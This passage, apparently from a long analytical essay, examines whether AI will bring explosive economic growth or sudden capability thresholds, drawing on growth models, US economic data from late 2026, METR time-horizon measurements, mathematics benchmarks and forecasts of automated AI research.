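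The critique of the 0.32 is stronger. That number describes human researchers adding to the existing stock of knowledge, and Foundation for American Innovation expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, which would eliminate the margin. The number could also be higher for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 0.6 after allowing for a decline in the average ability of human researchers as the profession grew, a problem that AI developers can avoid by copying their best model. They also note that research may require experiments to be done one after another, in which case adding researchers would hardly help. Nobody has good evidence on this for AI, so I. J. Good's conclusion that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion doesn't automatically follow.

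The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that people would want to consume so much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output many times over. They seem right about what people would want, but their reply assumes that most people would have the income to buy it.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

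Most economists are persuaded by the objection that an economy depends on many tasks at once, so the tasks machines can't do will hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They imagine machines becoming infinitely good at everything software now does. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so output would rise by roughly 2%. If machines became infinitely good at mental work accounting for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20%.

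These gains look surprisingly small, partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so workers whose jobs disappear do not take up other work. Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same formula but let these workers move to the remaining tasks, where they are the scarce input. The table shows how much difference this makes. "Elasticity" measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no single task is essential).

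| Share of the economy automated | Elasticity | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The last column is too optimistic for the short run, since it assumes that a programmer is immediately as useful in a hospital as a nurse. The truth is probably between the two columns, and closer to the last one the longer people have to retrain. Weak links limit output, but the limit could be very high. If output rose 27-fold over twenty years, it would grow by about 18% a year, even with a tenth of all tasks still needing people.

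Jones and Tonetti's fuller model lets machines take over more tasks as they improve, including tasks in research. They fitted it to American history, in which machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. By their estimate, 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had been limited to the tasks they did that year.

If AI continues this pattern, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and output becomes infinite around 2060. Both versions start from the same theory, so most of the disagreement is about how fast machines will improve. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches only 13% in 2040 even in the fast version, and expects earlier automation to raise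 it to at least 30% by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously they take weak links.

The historical half of the model is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each period, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the reported rate, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A forecast for 2075 that depends on this gap deserves little confidence, though the general point about weak links does not depend on it.

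They ran the slower version three times, assuming that machines eventually do every task, that 3% of tasks always need people, or that the share needing people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the first case growth eventually explodes, and in the second it falls to about the rate at which people improve. Perhaps their most useful result is that all three runs look the same for the first 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't tell during that time which assumption was right.

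*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### People filling the gaps

Weak links also suggest that AI's effects should arrive gradually. Suppose a scientific project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person an hour. When AI can do 5 of them, people do the other 95, and when it can do 15, people do the other 85. AI never suddenly takes over from people, because people still do the tasks it can't.

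This is a good argument against a sudden jump early on, but the last tasks AI learns matter far more than the first. Suppose AI learns ten more of the tasks every year and does them almost instantly. The number of projects a team can finish rises by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year AI learns the last ten tasks, and human time no longer limits the work.

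So gap-filling smooths the approach to a threshold without removing it. The last tasks may also be the hardest, which would stretch the final stage over decades, or another limit, such as computing power or laboratory equipment, may become the main constraint first. Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that an AI that is superhuman at only one thing, such as writing software, could already do great damage in the wrong hands. Growth figures are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI has become.

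### Land before 1800 and labour today

Coal made Britain's growth much less dependent on land, and AI might make growth much less dependent on labour. But farming left people as dependent on land as before, which may help explain why it is so hard to find any lasting effect of farming on the growth rate.

Trammell and Korinek use a formula for growth with a fixed resource. If each input keeps a constant share of income, long-run growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by the share of income going to inputs that nobody can produce more of. The table applies the formula to technology that improves by 1% a year.

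| Share of income going to inputs that can't grow | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 60% (roughly labour's share today) | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% (natural resources, if machines replace labour) | 20% |

The step from 60% to 20% has a much smaller effect than the step from 20% to 5%. An economy could automate most work and still grow no faster than some fast-developing countries already have.

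The comparison with coal holds only if the AI sector becomes a large part of the economy and needs very little labour along its whole supply chain. People follow the first condition closely but give the second much less attention. Researchers could measure the second now, without guessing what future AI will be able to do, by adding up the wages paid at each stage, from designing and making chips to building data centres, generating electricity and writing applications.

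Counting only the wages AI companies pay their own staff would understate labour's share of AI revenue. Suppose a company earns $100 from AI services, pays its staff $10 and spends $70 on chips, buildings and power. If 30% of that $70 ends up as wages at its suppliers and their suppliers, labour's share is 31%, not 10%. If this share fell year after year while the sector grew, it would be decent evidence that AI was ceasing to depend on labour. If it stayed near 30%, shortages of electricians, engineers and construction workers would keep limiting rapid growth in AI. There seems to be no serious estimate of this share yet.

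The comparison has weaknesses too. Before 1800 people used land mostly to produce food, fuel and fibre, and coal could directly replace the fuel. Labour has thousands of uses, and customers sometimes want a person for the job, such as a carer or a priest. As people get richer they may spend more on these services, which would keep labour's share high however cheap everything else became. Growth in British output per person also rose only to about 1% a year over several decades, not to an explosive rate, partly because labour became the next bottleneck. An economy that no longer depended on labour would presumably run into a new limit, and nobody knows how soon.

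### The American economy in late 2026

If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast and labour's share of income should be falling. The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3% by the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and business investment driven by AI. But growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That increase was at the low end of the range over the previous two years and slightly below the average for 1947 to 2007.

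Most of AI's visible economic effect so far comes from building data centres rather than from using them. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this construction has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". A boom in railways or housing could have raised GDP in the same way, so these figures are not evidence that the feedback between output and machine labour has begun.

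Labour's share of income fits the story better. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Landowners' share of British income fell by more than half during industrialisation, so the comparison with land would lead us to expect a falling share for labour, the scarce input today. But labour's share has fallen far less than landowners' share did, and high profits for a few large companies could lower it without machines replacing anyone. Because productivity is growing at an ordinary pace, high profits are at least as likely an explanation as automation.

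These figures are evidence against the view that AI had already transformed the economy by late 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the next decade, because Jones and Tonetti's model produces slow growth at this stage whether or not growth later explodes. Davidson wrote in 2021 that the lack of any sign in economic data was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years, but not beyond. Five years later the data look much the same but AI has improved greatly, so forecasters who expect a sudden change now rely mainly on measurements of what AI systems can do.

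## Thresholds and smooth trends in AI progress so far

A threshold in AI could take two forms. AI systems might suddenly become much more capable once some input, such as computing power, passes a certain level. Or their ability might rise steadily while its effects jump, because passing some standard turns a system of little use into a very useful one. Researchers have argued about sudden gains in ability since 2022, when language models seemed to pick up some skills all at once. Most of the evidence about sudden effects dates from 2026.

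### Emergent abilities

Language models get better at predicting the next word as they grow and train on more text, and this improvement follows a smooth curve that developers can forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues pointed out that particular skills often don't follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters got almost no problems right, but scores rose steeply above that size. Researchers could not have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

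Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Tests of arithmetic usually gave no credit unless every digit was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right 3% of the time, and at 90% per digit this rises to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

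This shows that a forecaster could have predicted many of the jumps by tracking a better measure. The models may still have become useful suddenly, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little from four correct digits out of five.

Later work found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, scores were no better than guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, even with partial credit. Anthropic researchers had found in 2022 that small models learn to continue repeated patterns within a short stretch of training, when a particular circuit forms. But this produced only a small bump in the overall error curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan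 and colleagues predicted many supposedly emergent skills from weaker models' scores on other tests. So there are real thresholds for individual skills, but little sign of one that raises ability in general.

### How steady gains add up over many steps

Long tasks, like long sums, are all-or-nothing. A task might have 20 steps, for example, and a mistake at any of them would ruin it.

| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step task | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
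|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 95% | 36% | 13 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 690 |

Each time the error rate halves, the AI can handle tasks about twice as long. Someone with a 20-step job would see the AI fail for years and then, fairly quickly, begin to work most of the time, even though the error rate had fallen at the same pace throughout. A 5-step job would pass this point earlier and a 200-step job later. Many separate thresholds can therefore add up to a smooth trend, as they did when different British industries switched to steam.

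A broad jump could still come from an ability that affects every step. If an AI with 95% success per step learns to notice and fix four fifths of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99%. It then completes the 20-step task 82% of the time instead of 36%, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve relating the human time to the AI's chance of success. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Most of the figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026),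 and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

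Time horizons have grown faster in recent years. They doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. On its older task set, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. But it can't explain the pace since Sonnet 3.7, which was already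 past the easy range, because the horizon still doubled about every 97 days from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6.

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction without changing the doubling times.

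Factors other than length also affect whether a model completes a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes simply built up step by step, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. The 20-step example shows how a threshold could arise, but it is therefore only a rough model of what limits AI.

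By spring 2026, METR's time-horizon test was running out of hard tasks. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and for 26 of its 31 longest tasks it had only estimated how long people would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of them useful.

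### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of ability by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of them, namely METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

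Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. So the AI data, like the data on world output, don't show whether growth came in steps or accelerated continuously. Either way, the faster progress probably came from a new training method and more computing power spent on each answer, rather than from an old method passing a critical size.

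The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for these conditions, but the result may also reflect limited data, since only about a year of it predates reasoning models. The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error.

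The trend may have bent a second time in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data, including scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

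Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the public part and suggests that the data fit a substantial jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, plus a rise in the slope to about 1.6 times its earlier value. Todd had warned, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR thinks training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but Anthropic also removed the evidence for this.

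Even a real doubling would not show that AI research has become a runaway process. The threshold for that is 1, meaning that each round of improvement leads to one more. METR's guess implies that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which requires each round to lead to only about 0.4 of another. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 0.6. But some of the benefit of recent models may not have arrived yet, in which case the true figure is higher than 0.4, and it may also be rising.

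### Crossing the human range

If the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains produced a large gap in ability, the gap between an average person and a genius should be tiny by comparison, and AI should cross it almost at once. AI Impacts tested this by estimating how long AI took to go from ordinary to outstanding human performance. The first four rows below are its estimates.

| Task | Human range | Years to cross it |
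|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the best player | about 50 |
| Go | beginner to better than the best player | at least 30 |
| The video game StarCraft | untrained to top professional | about 20 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | untrained to trained person | about 3 |
| Competition mathematics | graduate student to olympiad gold medallist | about 2 |

The last row uses a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. A computer science graduate student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist scored 90%. The best AI at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50% that month. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024.

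Chess and Go show that the range of human ability can be wide. AI has crossed that range faster in recent years, but this may be because companies now spend far more on AI, and because models start by learning from what people have written. Either would shorten the crossing even if the range were as wide as ever. Chess programs also improved at much the same pace before and after they beat the world champion, with no jump in ability at that level.

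### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Passing the best humans matters more when AI works on questions that nobody has answered. Tier 4, the most difficult part of the FrontierMath problem set, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

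That rise looks like a jump, but steady improvement would produce much the same scores. In the model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance of solving a question is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the AI's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1, all the questions are equally hard, and ability rises by 0.5 a month from a starting point 3 units below the difficulty.

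| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 12 | 3 | 95% |
| 14 | 4 | 98% |

The score rises 3 points in the first month and 12 in the seventh, although ability rises by the same amount in both. We therefore can't tell from FrontierMath scores alone whether progress in mathematics sped up.

Major proofs came within weeks of the 97.6% score. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to argue that certain problems can't be solved much faster. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work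 grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*). Decades of human work had lowered the known upper limit from 3 to about 2.37. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month.

These proofs are the clearest case so far of AI's effects jumping while its ability may have risen smoothly. The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the famous open problems, so a system slightly weaker than they are will solve almost none, while a slightly stronger one can work through a backlog built up over decades. The transatlantic speed record jumped similarly once aeroplanes could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

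This explanation is also a reason to expect the burst to fade in part, because the stock contains a limited number of problems just beyond human reach. A proposed drug or economic policy, unlike a proof, may take years to test, so a system that passed the best humans in those fields would have slower effects.

### AI's share of AI research

AI research is the field where a jump in AI's effects would matter most for further progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did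 none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models judge how far AI had automated each kind. Outsiders have reason to be wary of a model's ratings of its own contribution. The rise in automation may also look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of the level that counts as leading, a modest improvement could move a quarter of them past it at once.

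The 26% figure is also too small to explain much of METR's estimated speed-up. If it reflects working time, and Claude had done all of that work without human effort, people could have completed about 35% more work. The real gain would be smaller because supervision takes time. Most of any 1.7-fold speed-up must therefore come from the much larger share of work that people and AI do together, or from better research ideas.

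Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the total gain using the amount of code that Anthropic staff produce, which by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its 2021–24 level. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Doubling what researchers get done wouldn't double the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power.

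Choosing which experiments to run may be harder to automate than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments, the same coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

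Efficiency on the TasteVal tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This implies the best models went from about a quarter of the top experts' efficiency to more than twice it in ten months, which fits a steady trend with no jump at the human level. But researchers can measure the results of these tasks. Every AI-designed evaluation in METR's test failed, which suggests that models' judgement is still much weaker when nobody can score the outcome automatically.

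OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company found that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

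### Forecasts of automated research

METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to bring its predictions forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

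| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic published | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on Epoch's index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

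The speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance below 4% of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The speed-up also came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to far exceeding human ability during 2027.

The five dates agree more closely than their evidence justifies. Several methods extend trends from the past year at one company, and the full model's date depends on METR's estimate. If we use METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, and keep the guess that AI causes 80% of the speed-up, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up to anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate.

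Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is only limited evidence that none will appear later, because weak links limit progress most once AI does nearly everything else, and Anthropic's staff still led or shared most of the work.

The forecasters also don't know how to recognise the threshold in advance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to all its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's time-horizon trend could therefore continue unchanged without showing when AI will replace researchers.

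*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the most detailed sceptical reading. It compares benchmark results with success rates on work inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's index suggests that the best AI in September 2026 could do tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability. On real work, Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but it is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Naam adds that the length of tasks AI could do on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied.

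Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, and METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But a horizon at 80% reliability is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam also considers. If agents failed at a steady rate for each hour of work, 46% success on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the same 46% would imply an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, close to Naam's figure. Some of the gap may therefore reflect badly specified tasks rather than limits in the AI's ability.

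In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were the most mistaken. AI experts also underestimated progress, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway there.

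*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting that benchmarks would rise faster than they did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Their later model, however, underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.
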